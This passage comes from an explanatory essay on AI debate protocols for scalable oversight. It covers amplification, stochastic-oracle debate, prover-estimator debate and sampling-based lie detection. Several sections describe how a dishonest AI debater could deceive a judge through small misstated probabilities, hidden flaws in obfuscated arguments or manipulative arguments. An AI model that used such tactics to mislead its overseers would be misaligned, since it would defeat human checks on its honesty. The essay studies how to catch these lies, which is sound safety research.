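When δ is below the threshold, the answer is guaranteed only to stay better than a guess. At δ = 15%, the layers triple the initial error rate, so a single original answer would be more reliable.

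Von Neumann also pointed out that a system of this kind cannot be more reliable than its last component. Software can count votes without error, but a person has to decide whether three considerations together establish a conclusion. If that decision is the last step, the error rate of the whole tree cannot be lower than that person's.

No arrangement of three-input components avoids the threshold if each component passes its output to only one other. Hajek and Weller proved this in 1991, according to *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003), which extends the result to any odd number of inputs. With five inputs, the threshold rises to about 23%.

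Errors are harder to control in real computations, which must do other work besides voting. Von Neumann alternated layers of computation with layers of voting, which works only if δ is below 0.73%. The number of components also roughly triples with each layer of the original machine, so a machine ten layers deep grows about 59,000-fold. Von Neumann called the procedure impractical and then studied machines that carry each message on a large bundle of wires. If the three inputs to a vote may fail together, the best general guarantee is an error rate of at most δ + 3e, and this bound gets worse at every layer.

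### Searching deeper and choosing worse

Game-playing programs give a practical example of layered judgements going wrong. A typical chess program looks a few moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards assuming both sides choose their best moves. A player is winning if at least one move wins against every reply. The levels of the game tree therefore alternate between those where the player needs only one winning branch and those where every branch must win. Debates have the same structure, since Alice needs one statement that survives every reply from Bob.

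*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes an infinite class of games in which searching deeper makes the choice of move "more and more random". Programmers had generally assumed that searching deeper gives better moves.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two moves in every position, and the program labels a fraction x of the positions at the bottom as wins, independently of one another. Going up two layers, one that needs either branch and one that needs both, changes the fraction to

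(1 − (1 − x)²)²

If x starts at 50%, it rises to 56% after two layers, 65% after four and 90% after eight. If x starts at 30%, it falls to 6% after eight. Only a starting value of about 38.2% does not change. With any other starting value, almost all the positions near the top end up with the same label, so the program has little basis for preferring one move to another.

Nau tested this on two artificial games in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983). In both, every square on the starting board belongs to one of the two players. They take turns cutting the remaining board into equal strips and discarding all but one, and the owner of the last square wins. The program estimates a position by counting the remaining squares each player owns. In one game the squares' owners are independent, while in the other, squares close together in the game tree tend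 to have the same owner.

With five strips per turn and seven moves left, a program looking one move ahead in the independent version chose correctly 59.4% of the time. Looking five moves ahead reduced this to 53.8%. Choosing at random between a winning and a losing move would give 50%. In the version with similar neighbours, the same change raised accuracy from 96.9% to 99.8%. With two strips per turn instead of five, deeper search also raised accuracy in the independent version, from 76% to 81%. Each figure comes from 3,200 simulated games.

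Nau also reports Judea Pearl's result that, for a certain class of games, searching deeper makes the decision worse unless the error of the estimates falls by more than half with each additional level of search. The problem disappeared when Pearl made some lines of play end early, at random points throughout the tree. Chess has many such early endings, and its positions change only a little with each move, which may be why chess programs benefit from searching deeper.

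Later work confirmed that it matters whether neighbouring positions have similar values. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) compared the proposed explanations for why looking further ahead can make play worse. The effect is strongest when there are many moves to choose from, when nearby positions have unrelated values, and when the estimates take only a few distinct values, according to the summary of that paper in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024). Nguyen and Ramanujan also found the effect in the family of search methods behind the Go program AlphaGo, which average results instead of assuming best play. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau) argues that every game that both players can win should contain some regions where looking further ahead hurts. Zuckerman,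 Wilson and Nau changed the search to recognise such regions and stop early.

A decomposition tree with many branches, unrelated sub-questions and yes-or-no answers has all three features that Nau and colleagues identified. However, splitting a claim is supposed to produce easier questions, so the judge's error rate should fall with depth. Pearl's result suggests that a slow fall may not be enough. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time about a claim and 15% of the time about its parts, another round of splitting could easily make the verdict less accurate.

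Errors can pass up through the layers in the long procedure, where the judge answers every question in the tree. A debate between perfect players avoids this because it ends in one ruling. But real debaters must plan ahead using imperfect guesses about how the judge will rule, and a debater who plans further ahead on bad guesses may choose worse arguments.

### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, ran into accumulating errors while studying how to build a capable AI system from many copies of a weaker one. A team of ten copies fails almost 10% of the time if each copy misbehaves 1% of the time and one bad copy can spoil the result. A team made of such teams fails even more often. Christiano uses "reliability amplification" to mean turning a system that usually works into one that fails much less often.

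The proposed method starts with three copies of the system. They discuss the decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of. The action with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random.

Let ε be the chance that a given copy is bad. If all three are good, the result is good. The chance that two or more are bad is only about 3ε², so the important case is exactly one bad copy, which has probability about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time, giving an overall failure rate of about ε, the same as for a single copy. The method therefore improves on a single copy only if the good copies recognise good proposals better than chance. If the bad proposal wins 10% of the time instead of a third, a failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.3%.

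Ordinary majority voting only has to count answers, because copies that work correctly all give the same one. But an open-ended decision may have many good answers, so copies need to recognise good answers that differ from their own. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies with good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, nothing can bring the failure rate below 1%.

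A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others may win them over, so the copies need roughly equal abilities. Assessing proposals also takes time away from thinking about the problem. When a task takes many steps, the copies need a shared plan, because if one copy's plan wins the first vote and that copy later fails, the other two may not know how to carry on.

A judge ruling on a leaf doesn't need most of this, because the answer is yes or no and votes are easy to count. It matters more for splitting a claim, since there may be many good splits and three honest people may each choose a different one.

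Christiano hoped to alternate between combining copies to gain ability and voting to regain reliability. Whether this works depends on the starting failure rate. Suppose combining multiplies the failure rate by ten and voting performs as well as an ideal majority of three. Each cycle then reduces the failure rate only if it starts below about a third of a percent. For example, a rate of 0.1% rises to 1% after combining and falls to 0.03% after voting, while a rate of 1% rises to 10% and falls only to 2.8%.

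All this assumes a small chance of failure on every input. On questions where each copy will probably fail, voting makes failure more likely, just as it raised the chance of error with five judges from 60% to 68%. Christiano assigns such questions to a separate problem, security amplification, which deals with attacks, his term for messages that cause a system to stop cooperating. Voting doesn't help there, because a clever manipulative argument that makes one copy misbehave would do the same to ten. Reliability amplification is for failures that strike by chance, as when a normally helpful person wakes up one day in a million wanting to cause havoc.

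The proposed defence is to break every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person inventing questions at random would come up with Q. The less likely the question, the more complex it is. The hope is that people can answer large questions using only pieces simpler than the simplest attack. Christiano thought a careful person would probably be safe with questions as likely as one in 100 million, a range that testers could search directly, and probably unsafe with questions as unlikely as one in 10³⁰. The price is that some abilities disappear. A translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate it badly.

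Dividing a question into small pieces is a reasonable defence against elaborate manipulation, which is hard to fit into a short question, but it protects much less against ordinary mistakes. "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" is a short and common question, and people who believe that it is will get it wrong however finely the larger question has been divided. The method also needs people to answer the simple pieces correctly, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

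### Checking one's own checks

Every method so far relies on checkers who can be wrong. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that this fallibility should destroy all confidence. Anyone who reaches a conclusion should allow for the chance of having made a mistake. But the estimate of that chance is also a fallible judgement, so it needs its own correction, and so on without end. Hume held that each correction lowers the original confidence further, until none remains. People keep their beliefs anyway, which Hume took as evidence that belief does not rest on reasoning alone.

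In the simplest version of the argument, each level multiplies confidence by 99%. Confidence falls below one half after 69 levels and approaches zero as more are added.

The philosophers David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg reply that the probability need not fall to zero. The multiplication leaves out the cases in which a check was faulty but the judgement was right anyway. Let u be the probability that a judgement is right if the check on it was sound, and v the probability that it is right if the check was faulty. If p is the probability that the check was sound, then the judgement is right with probability

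up + v(1 − p)

If every check depends on a further check in the same way, without end, this settles at

v/(1 − u + v)

With u = 99% and v = 50%, the result is 98%. It is zero only when v is zero, that is, when a faulty check always goes with a false conclusion. More distant checks matter less, because each level shrinks their effect by the factor u − v, which is 0.49 here. Doubts about the tenth check cannot change the final figure by as much as a tenth of a percentage point.

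This refutes the claim that confidence must vanish, but a probability above zero may still be useless. For the light-switch log, u is 1 − e and v is e, so the formula gives exactly 50%, no better than guessing. Extra levels of checking are harmless only if a judgement has a good chance of being right even when the check on it was faulty.

Hume also noted that merchants arrange their accounts so that the figures can be checked against one another, which makes the total more reliable than the bookkeeper's skill alone would make it.

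### How linked steps can make a long proof credible

*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) develops a similar idea for mathematics. If a mathematician makes an error on 0.1% of steps, a proof of more than about 700 steps more likely than not contains an error. Yet mathematicians are confident in much longer proofs. Viteri and DeDeo explain this confidence by describing a proof as a network in which many claims support several others, so a reader can reach the same conclusion by more than one route.

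Independent lines of argument can reduce the chance of error. A single line of 20 steps, each wrong 1% of the time, has an 18% chance of containing an error. With two independent lines of ten such steps, each line enough to prove the result, the chance that both contain an error is 0.9%.

Their model of a reader goes further, because it lets belief travel in both directions. A claim becomes more credible if the claims it rests on look true, and also if the claims that follow from it look true. The simulated reader goes through the proof repeatedly, marking each claim true or false and tending to bring it into line with the claims linked to it. A number β sets how strongly linked claims influence each other, and it corresponds to an error rate per link of

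1/(1 + e^(2β))

where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. The reader starts with a mild tendency to believe each claim.

Viteri and DeDeo ran the model on 48 proofs written in Coq, a system in which a computer checks every step, and on four networks taken from human texts. With an error rate of 1% per link, the reader's average belief in the final theorem was between 93% and more than 99.9% for the Coq proofs. It was 98.9% for the Four Colour Theorem, whose network has 12,407 claims. Multiplying together the probabilities that each step is correct would instead give a probability with more than 50 zeros after the decimal point. As the links become more reliable, belief jumps from uncertainty to near-certainty around a critical error rate rather than rising gradually.

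The jump depends on the cross-links. Viteri and DeDeo say it cannot occur in a single chain of steps, or in tree-like networks where cutting a few links isolates a large part. A decomposition tree is such a network, since each sub-claim supports only the claim above it. Splitting an argument for a debate may therefore remove the connections that made the whole credible, unless debaters can appeal to them when the judge rules on a step.

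Disbelief can spread through a network of proof steps as easily as belief. Proofs made of modules whose steps are tightly linked limit the damage, because doubt about one module does not easily reach the others. Beyond a certain point, strengthening the links that carry confidence from the conclusion back to earlier steps lowers certainty, because the reader's opinion of every step comes to depend on the conclusion and the axioms can no longer correct it.

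The model describes how a reader comes to believe a proof, whether or not the proof is sound. One of the four human texts was Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of philosophy set out in the style of geometry. In the model, belief in its final proposition was 90.6%, much higher than most philosophers' would be. In *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, a later version of the work, Viteri and DeDeo point to the Euler characteristic, a formula relating the corners, edges and faces of a solid. Gaps in its proof lasted a long time because the steps seemed so obviously true that people overlooked flaws in more basic claims. A debate judge who accepts a step because the conclusion sounds right is reasoning backward in the same way. This is the belief bias that Irving and colleagues worried about in 2018.

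## What can debate guarantee when the judge's answers are random?

Most of the theorems on debate use an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, but people disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier answers. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem for an oracle whose answers are random. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does only somewhat more work than it would take to solve the problem directly, and the judge does far less.

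Each query to the random oracle draws a person at random and returns that person's opinion. If 75% of people would call a study flawed, the oracle answers "flawed" with probability 75%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers already make the same assumption when they train language models on human ratings.

### Why tiny errors matter

Suppose a program shows a contract to T people and approves it only if none of them objects. If nobody would ever object, the program always approves. If each person has a 1/T chance of objecting, the program approves with probability (1 − 1/T)^T, or about 37% for large T. With T = 1,000, raising each person's chance of objecting from 0 to 0.1% therefore lowers the chance of approval by about 63 percentage points. A dishonest debater could exploit this by misstating every probability by an amount too small for anyone to notice.

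The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the program may be. Let M be a program that takes T steps, some of which ask the oracle O a yes-or-no question, and write 1 for "yes". M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x and every other oracle O′,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| ≤ K · max |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

where M^O(x) is the program's output when O answers its questions, and the maximum is over all questions z. (The published definition has < in place of ≤, but that fails when the two oracles are identical.) In other words, if no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the output's probability changes by at most K points. Every program meets the condition with K = T, since a one-point change affects each step at most 1% of the time. The theorem is useful only when K is much smaller.

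Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast two ways of summarising a population's answers to a yes-or-no question: the mean and the XOR, or parity. A program that picks one person at random and reports their answer outputs "yes" with a probability equal to the mean. If everyone's probability of answering "yes" rises by one percentage point, so does the program's, so its K is 1. The XOR is much less stable because a single wrong answer reverses it, as in the log of light-switch flips. For 1,000 people, its K can be as high as 1,000.

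K can also depend on the oracle. Consider a program that asks 1,001 people and reports the majority answer. If opinion is evenly split, a small shift in opinion often changes the result, and K is about 25. If 90% of people agree, a small shift changes almost nothing, and K is about 2.3.

The same program may therefore be stable on a clear case and fragile on a borderline one. The published definition requires one value of K to work for every input. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* gives a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and requires the condition only for the input under debate. This makes the theorem slightly stronger, since fragility on other inputs no longer matters.

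### A debate about caffeine

In the paper's main example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. The plan is to search the literature, discard any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. The remaining steps are to combine the results statistically and look for why the studies differ. Much of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement.

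The plan is the program M. Alice claims that M would output "yes" with probability at least 2/3 if people made all the judgements, and Bob disputes this.

Alice could cheat easily if she only had to write down an answer for each study. When 75% of people see a flaw, "flawed" and "sound" are both answers that a real person might give, so she could always choose the one that suited her conclusion. The protocol makes her state a probability instead, and chance decides the answer. Each step goes as follows:

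1. Alice states the probability that a random person would answer "yes", given the earlier results that the question depends on.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's stated probability, the answer is "yes". Otherwise it is "no". Alice adds the answer to the record.
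4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it.

Suppose Alice says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. Bob's copy gives 0.72 and Alice's gives 0.61. These add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves a joint number of 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and Alice leaves it out. The joint number is uniformly random as long as at least one debater chooses at random, so neither can control it alone. The debaters use copies because a debater who saw the other's number first could choose their own to produce any joint number.

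If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to a large sample of people. Alice wins if the share who say "flawed" is close enough to 75%. Otherwise Bob wins, whether the share is higher or lower. If Bob stops at a mechanical step, the judge can redo the calculation instead. If Bob never stops the debate, the last answer in the record is the verdict, and the judge asks nobody.

Against an honest Alice, Bob usually does better by letting the debate run. Stopping at a correct step gives him less than a 2% chance of winning, while the program may answer "no" up to a third of the time. He gains by stopping only when the random draws have gone so badly for him that he is almost certain to lose.

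In another version of the theorem, Alice writes the plan instead of the researcher, along with a step-by-step justification of it. The program then checks that every step of the plan is clearly correct and carries out the plan. The guarantee is the same, but the judge may have to decide whether part of the plan is sound, which is probably harder than deciding whether one study is flawed.

### What the theorem says

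The theorem covers any K-Lipschitz program that answers "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the claim is true and below 1/3 when it is false. It guarantees completeness c = 3/5 and soundness s = 2/5, so the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge makes on the order of K² oracle queries, regardless of T.

The constants in the protocol all come from d, which is 150K rounded up to a whole number. The 2024 ICML version keeps the constants from the 2023 preprint. This table shows what they require.

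| Quantity | Formula | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 150K, rounded up | 150 | 1,500 |
| Accuracy an honest Alice aims for | 1/(8d) | 1/1,200 | 1/12,000 |
| Judge's tolerance | 1/(4d) | 1/600 | 1/6,000 |
| Gap at which an honest Bob stops the debate | 1/(2d) | 1/300 | 1/3,000 |
| People the judge asks if Bob stops | 192d² ln 100 | 19.9 million | 2.0 billion |
| Samples each honest debater draws per step, for T = 1,000 | 192d² ln(100T) | 50 million | 5.0 billion |

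The tolerance is the sum of two allowances, one for error in Alice's stated probability and one for error in the judge's sample. At K = 1, if Alice is honest, her probability and the sample are both almost always within 1/1,200 of the truth, so they almost always agree to within 1/600. At the caffeine step, Alice wins if between 74.83% and 75.17% of the sample say the study is flawed.

Bob needs some tolerance too, so he will let small lies pass. If Alice lies by more than 1/200 at a single step, Bob will almost certainly stop the debate, and the judge will then almost certainly rule for him. Alice can tell smaller lies at every step, but the Lipschitz condition limits their combined effect on the outcome to 1/150. For a program with a larger K, d is proportionally larger, so Bob and the judge must be stricter to keep the combined effect equally small.

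The final probabilities follow from adding up everything that can go wrong. For a true claim, the program answers "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and small errors in Alice's estimates may lower this by 1/150. The proof multiplies the result by 49/50 in case one of her estimates is badly off, and by 49/50 again in case the judge's sample is misleading. This gives 63.4%, which the theorem rounds down to 3/5. For a false claim, the probability that Alice wins is at most

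1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5

where the first term is the program's own chance of answering "yes" and the others cover small lies and sampling errors by Bob and the judge.

Winning 60% of the time is a weak guarantee for a single debate, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result strengthens it. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, explains that the success probabilities only need to exceed 1/2. The majority result of about 130 independent debates is wrong less than 1% of the time, as is the majority vote of 130 independent judges who are each wrong 40% of the time.

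### When the protocol saves work

Carrying out the plan directly takes at most T human judgements, while the debate takes on the order of K², so the debate saves work only when K is well below √T. An evenly split majority vote has a K of about 0.8√T, which is about where the saving disappears. For the light-switch log, K can be as large as T, so the debate could take on the order of T² judgements, far more than carrying out the plan directly.

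The constants make the comparison much less favourable to debate. At K = 1, the judge may have to ask 19.9 million people about one step, so the debate saves human effort only if the plan needs more than 19.9 million judgements. A meta-analysis of caffeine trials might need a few thousand. There also aren't 19.9 million people qualified to judge the methods of a caffeine trial.

These constants are far from optimal. The proof bounds the sampling error with a loose version of a standard inequality. With the equally standard Hoeffding's inequality, 3.3 million people are enough for the same accuracy. If d is 12K instead of 150K, the number of people falls to about 21,000, and the same proof guarantees that the judge accepts true claims at least 56% of the time and false ones at most 48% of the time. Telling these rates apart with a 1% error rate takes about 770 debates, but the total number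 of human answers still falls from as many as 2.6 billion to 16 million. The Lean version uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean constants where the two versions differ.

Even 21,000 answers about one study is a lot, so practical debates would have to accept a wider tolerance and a weaker guarantee. The theorem's main contribution is to show that the number of human answers doesn't have to grow with the length of the program.

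The debaters also need samples at every step. For a plan with 1,000 steps and K = 1, each honest debater needs about 50 billion samples in total. People don't have to supply these, because in training the debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge consults real raters. After training, users run the debate without human raters and trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

The protocol tolerates a great deal of randomness in human answers but hardly any error in the debaters' predictions of them. At K = 1, an honest Alice must know the share of people who would call a study flawed to within a tenth of a percentage point. If she says 75% and the true share is 76%, she loses when Bob stops the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may overestimate what AI systems can do, and leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough for the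 debaters.

### Which human errors it covers

The theorem handles disagreement between raters well. If a quarter of people would answer a question differently from the rest, neither side has to pretend that it has one obvious answer. The theorem handles momentary slips in the same way, since misreading a question 1% of the time only changes the probabilities slightly.

But the debate does not remove these slips from the answer, so the program must be reliable enough without it. If each entry has a 1% chance of being misread, the tally of the 100-entry light-switch log is right only 57% of the time, which is below 2/3, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

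The remedy is to write majority voting into the program. If five people read each entry and the majority decides, the tally is right 99.9% of the time. K also falls from about 43 to less than 5, which reduces the number of people the judge must ask by a factor of about 90. The extra readings add no work for the judge, because the debaters simulate them.

Systematic errors are different, because a verdict that reflects them still counts as correct, as it would with a fixed oracle. Suppose a trial has a serious flaw that only 10% of raters would notice. In this model, the correct probability for "flawed" is 10%. If Bob stops the debate, Alice will win if she stated 10% and lose if she stated 95%, even if she knows about the flaw. The program will therefore usually keep the trial. Training on these verdicts teaches the debaters to predict raters, even where the raters are wrong. This fits the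 aim stated in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, of producing the training incentives that unlimited human judgement would.

The Lipschitz condition gives some protection against small biases. If every rater is two percentage points too likely to call a study flawed, then with K = 1 the program's output probability moves by at most two points. But the condition gives no useful protection against a large error on even one question, because the bound depends on the biggest difference between the two oracles on any question. If 90% of raters are wrong about one study, that difference is 0.9, so with K = 1 the condition allows the output probability to move by 90 points.

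The actual effect may be much smaller. In a mean of 1,000 answers, one answer that is wrong 90% of the time moves the result by only 0.09 percentage points. The Lipschitz condition does not distinguish this case from one where the same error determines the whole result, because it does not account for how many questions people get wrong. A guarantee for judges who are badly wrong about a few questions needs a condition that limits the number of such questions.

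### The questions left open

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the theorem only partly deals with fallible judgement. They suggest two versions of their open question about an oracle that is wrong on some subset of questions. In one, the subset can be any of limited size. In the other, the subset is chosen at random, but the wrong answers can be anything.

The first version is harder for the honest debater, because the errors could fall where they do the most damage. For example, raters might misjudge only the largest caffeine trials, which most influence the combined result. If the errors fall at random, they will mostly land on studies that matter less, but a dishonest debater can still steer the debate towards them. In slides for the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues name this kind of exploitation as a problem for future work.

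They also suggest distinguishing two reasons why the oracle's answers might vary. A 75% share could mean that people apply different standards for what counts as a clear flaw, or that a quarter of them lack the knowledge to see the flaw. The protocol treats both cases the same way. In the second case, it would be better to find the people who have that knowledge, but a random sample gives their answers no extra weight.

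In their 2026 paper on how many bits a judge must read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the resources needed to consult human judgement as an open problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does count wrong answers. It shows that a judge can check a single AI system without an opponent if changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers would not change the result.

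## Which arguments can tolerate a few wrong sub-answers?

Suppose an AI system has written a research paper in the social sciences, and Alice has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. She and Bob agree that the assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Li and colleagues use this example to compare two arguments. In one, Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption, and in the other she says that 50 out of 99 do.

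A few wrong sub-answers hardly matter to the first argument. If 66 of 99 papers supported the assumption and a judge had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each one, the judge would almost certainly still find a majority in support. If only 50 supported it, the judge would find a majority only about 58% of the time.

### Catching a lie by sampling

Stability also makes a lie easier to catch. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption, but her conclusion is false. Then at most half of the papers support it, so she must have wrongly counted at least

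2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

of all the papers as support. If Bob picks at random from the two thirds that she counted, his chance of landing on a lie is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Bob doesn't need any idea where the lies are. Seventeen random picks give him a better than 99% chance of finding one, however many papers there are.

In the second argument, a single lie can turn 49 supporters into 50. If Bob checks one paper at random, he has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the lie, and he has to check all 50 to be sure. Li and colleagues think people should distrust such an argument anyway if each part depends on a fuzzy human judgement.

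### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, which depends on both the rule for combining sub-answers and the sub-answers Alice has given. A sensitive block is a set of sub-answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them were reversed. If Alice counts 66 of 99 papers as support, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block. If she counts 50, each of those 50 is a sensitive block by itself.

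Bob now gives every sub-claim i a weight t_i, so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is ρ:

ρ = min Σ t_i, with t_i ≥ 0 and Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the sub-claims in each sensitive block

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. It has a twin, which puts weights w_B on the sensitive blocks instead:

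ρ = max Σ w_B, with w_B ≥ 0 and Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain any given sub-claim

The two always have the same answer. One way to see why is to imagine a game in which Alice hides her lies in a sensitive block, which she may choose at random, and Bob looks at one sub-claim. The weights t_i give Bob's best way of searching, and the weights w_B give Alice's best way of hiding. If both play their best, Bob finds a lie with probability 1/ρ.

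For the 66 papers, a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With exactly two thirds of a very large number of papers, ρ is 4, which matches the 1/4 chance above. For a logical AND of n claims that Alice says are all true, each claim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is n.

The value of ρ depends on both the rule and what Alice is arguing for. To argue that a house is safe to buy, she must be right about the roof, the wiring and the foundations, so ρ is 3. To argue that it is unsafe because the wiring is bad, she only needs to be right about the wiring, so ρ is 1.

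The weights can also be unequal. Suppose the conclusion requires both a majority of the 99 papers and a thorough search for papers. The claim about the search needs a weight of 1, while each supporting paper still needs only 1/17. The weights total 4.9, so Bob should check the search about a fifth of the time. Chen and colleagues, who check a single AI system without an opponent, use a robustness condition that corresponds to the special case of equal weights.

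The measure predates its use in debate. Tal introduced it independently of Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, according to *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2016). Up to a constant factor, it equals Scott Aaronson's earlier measure, randomised certificate complexity, which is closely tied to how many places a checker must look at in an untrusted proof.

### Prover-estimator debate

Stability first became a requirement for debate in the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Their protocol, prover-estimator debate, answers the obfuscated arguments problem, in which nobody can locate a hidden flaw. Alice is the prover, who breaks claims down. Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely each piece is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

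1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob states a probability for each of them.
4. A trusted random process draws answers to the sub-claims using Bob's probabilities, and the combining rule turns them into an answer for the main claim. Alice gains if Bob's earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. If she said "about right", nothing changes hands.
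5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that as the claim.
6. At a leaf, the judge's answer takes the place of the random draw.

The stakes grow from round to round, so that one late win outweighs all the earlier losses.

For an example of a hidden flaw, suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor. If Bob had to pick the false sub-claim, he could only guess. In prover-estimator debate, he can give each interval a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know which one does either, so she will probably pick a true sub-claim, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. After another similar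 round, it will be off by about one point, and Alice gains very little from such small errors.

A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose the conclusion needs 100 true sub-claims, and Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Together these estimates imply that the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being true, yet Alice cannot point to any estimate that is off by more than one percentage point.

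The stability condition rules out arguments of this kind. If every sub-claim's probability changes by less than τ, the conclusion's probability must change by less than λτ, where λ is less than 1. (In the paper, τ and λ are written ε and ρ, and ρ does not mean fractional block sensitivity.) The main theorem uses λ = 1/2, so errors must shrink by more than half at each level. The Lipschitz condition for random judges was looser because it let errors grow by a factor of K.

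At τ = 10%, the limit is 5 percentage points. If three sub-claims are true and each is misjudged 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, which is within the limit. An AND of the same sub-claims is wrong 27% of the time, which exceeds it.

The theorem guarantees completeness and soundness in terms of average payoffs. Let N be the length of the question. If Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it, she earns at least (1 − τ)/N on average, whatever Bob does. If she lies on some questions, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to roughly 1/N times the share of questions she answers correctly. In equilibrium, she therefore answers a fraction greater than 1 − 4τ of the questions correctly.

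Soundness doesn't depend on stability. An honest Alice can lose the debate if her argument is unstable, but instability does not help a dishonest Alice win. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

The guarantee has some practical weaknesses. It holds on average over questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on a particular one. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's strategy. The proof shows only that Bob's strategy exists, and the procedure for constructing it would need the true answers.

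The amount of computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of sub-claims per split. The theory treats this factor as a constant because q does not grow with the length of the question. For an argument with N² steps and τ = 10%, though, the paper's formula gives a q of about 12,800 if we ignore its unspecified constant. The factor would then have more than 7,000 digits. Trained debaters may find strategies that need much less computation, but this does not follow from the theorem.

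### Sampling down the tree

Li and colleagues replace Bob's estimates with the weighted sampling described above. Everyone agrees in advance on a combining rule and a limit on ρ. After Alice has answered the question, each level of the debate has three steps:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers each of them. If the combining rule does not turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
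2. Bob solves the linear program to find ρ for her answers. If it is above the limit, she loses.
3. Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight t_i, and Alice must defend her answer to it at the next level.

After d levels, the debate reaches a leaf. Alice wins if her answer there matches the judge's.

If Alice's answer at some level is wrong and she has passed the first two checks, her wrong sub-answers must form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would correct the conclusion. The weights in that block add up to at least 1 and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong sub-answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The chance that he does so at every level, and so exposes her at the leaf, is at least

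ρ^(−d)

An honest Alice never loses, provided that she can find a decomposition tree within the limit and answer everything in it.

The chance of exposure in one run is small, so Bob repeats the debate. Li and colleagues show that on the order of ρ^d log N runs are enough to reduce the chance of missing a lie to an inverse power of N. This table shows the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of catching a lie in a three-level tree, assuming that every level has the same form and the judge is perfect. The first six rows also assume a large number of sub-claims.

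| What Alice says at each level | ρ | Chance of exposure per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% support the conclusion | 51 | 1 in 133,000 | 611,000 |
| 60% | 6 | 1 in 216 | 993 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| 75% | 3 | 1 in 27 | 123 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 1 in 11 | 51 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 in 8 | 35 |
| All of 100 necessary sub-claims are true | 100 | 1 in a million | 4.6 million |

A tree that splits every claim into 99 papers has 970,299 leaves after three levels, so 293 runs is a large saving.

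No other method can do much better without further assumptions. Li and colleagues prove that if every split in a tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, then reaching a verdict that is wrong with probability at most Q takes at least

(1 − 2Q)ρ^d

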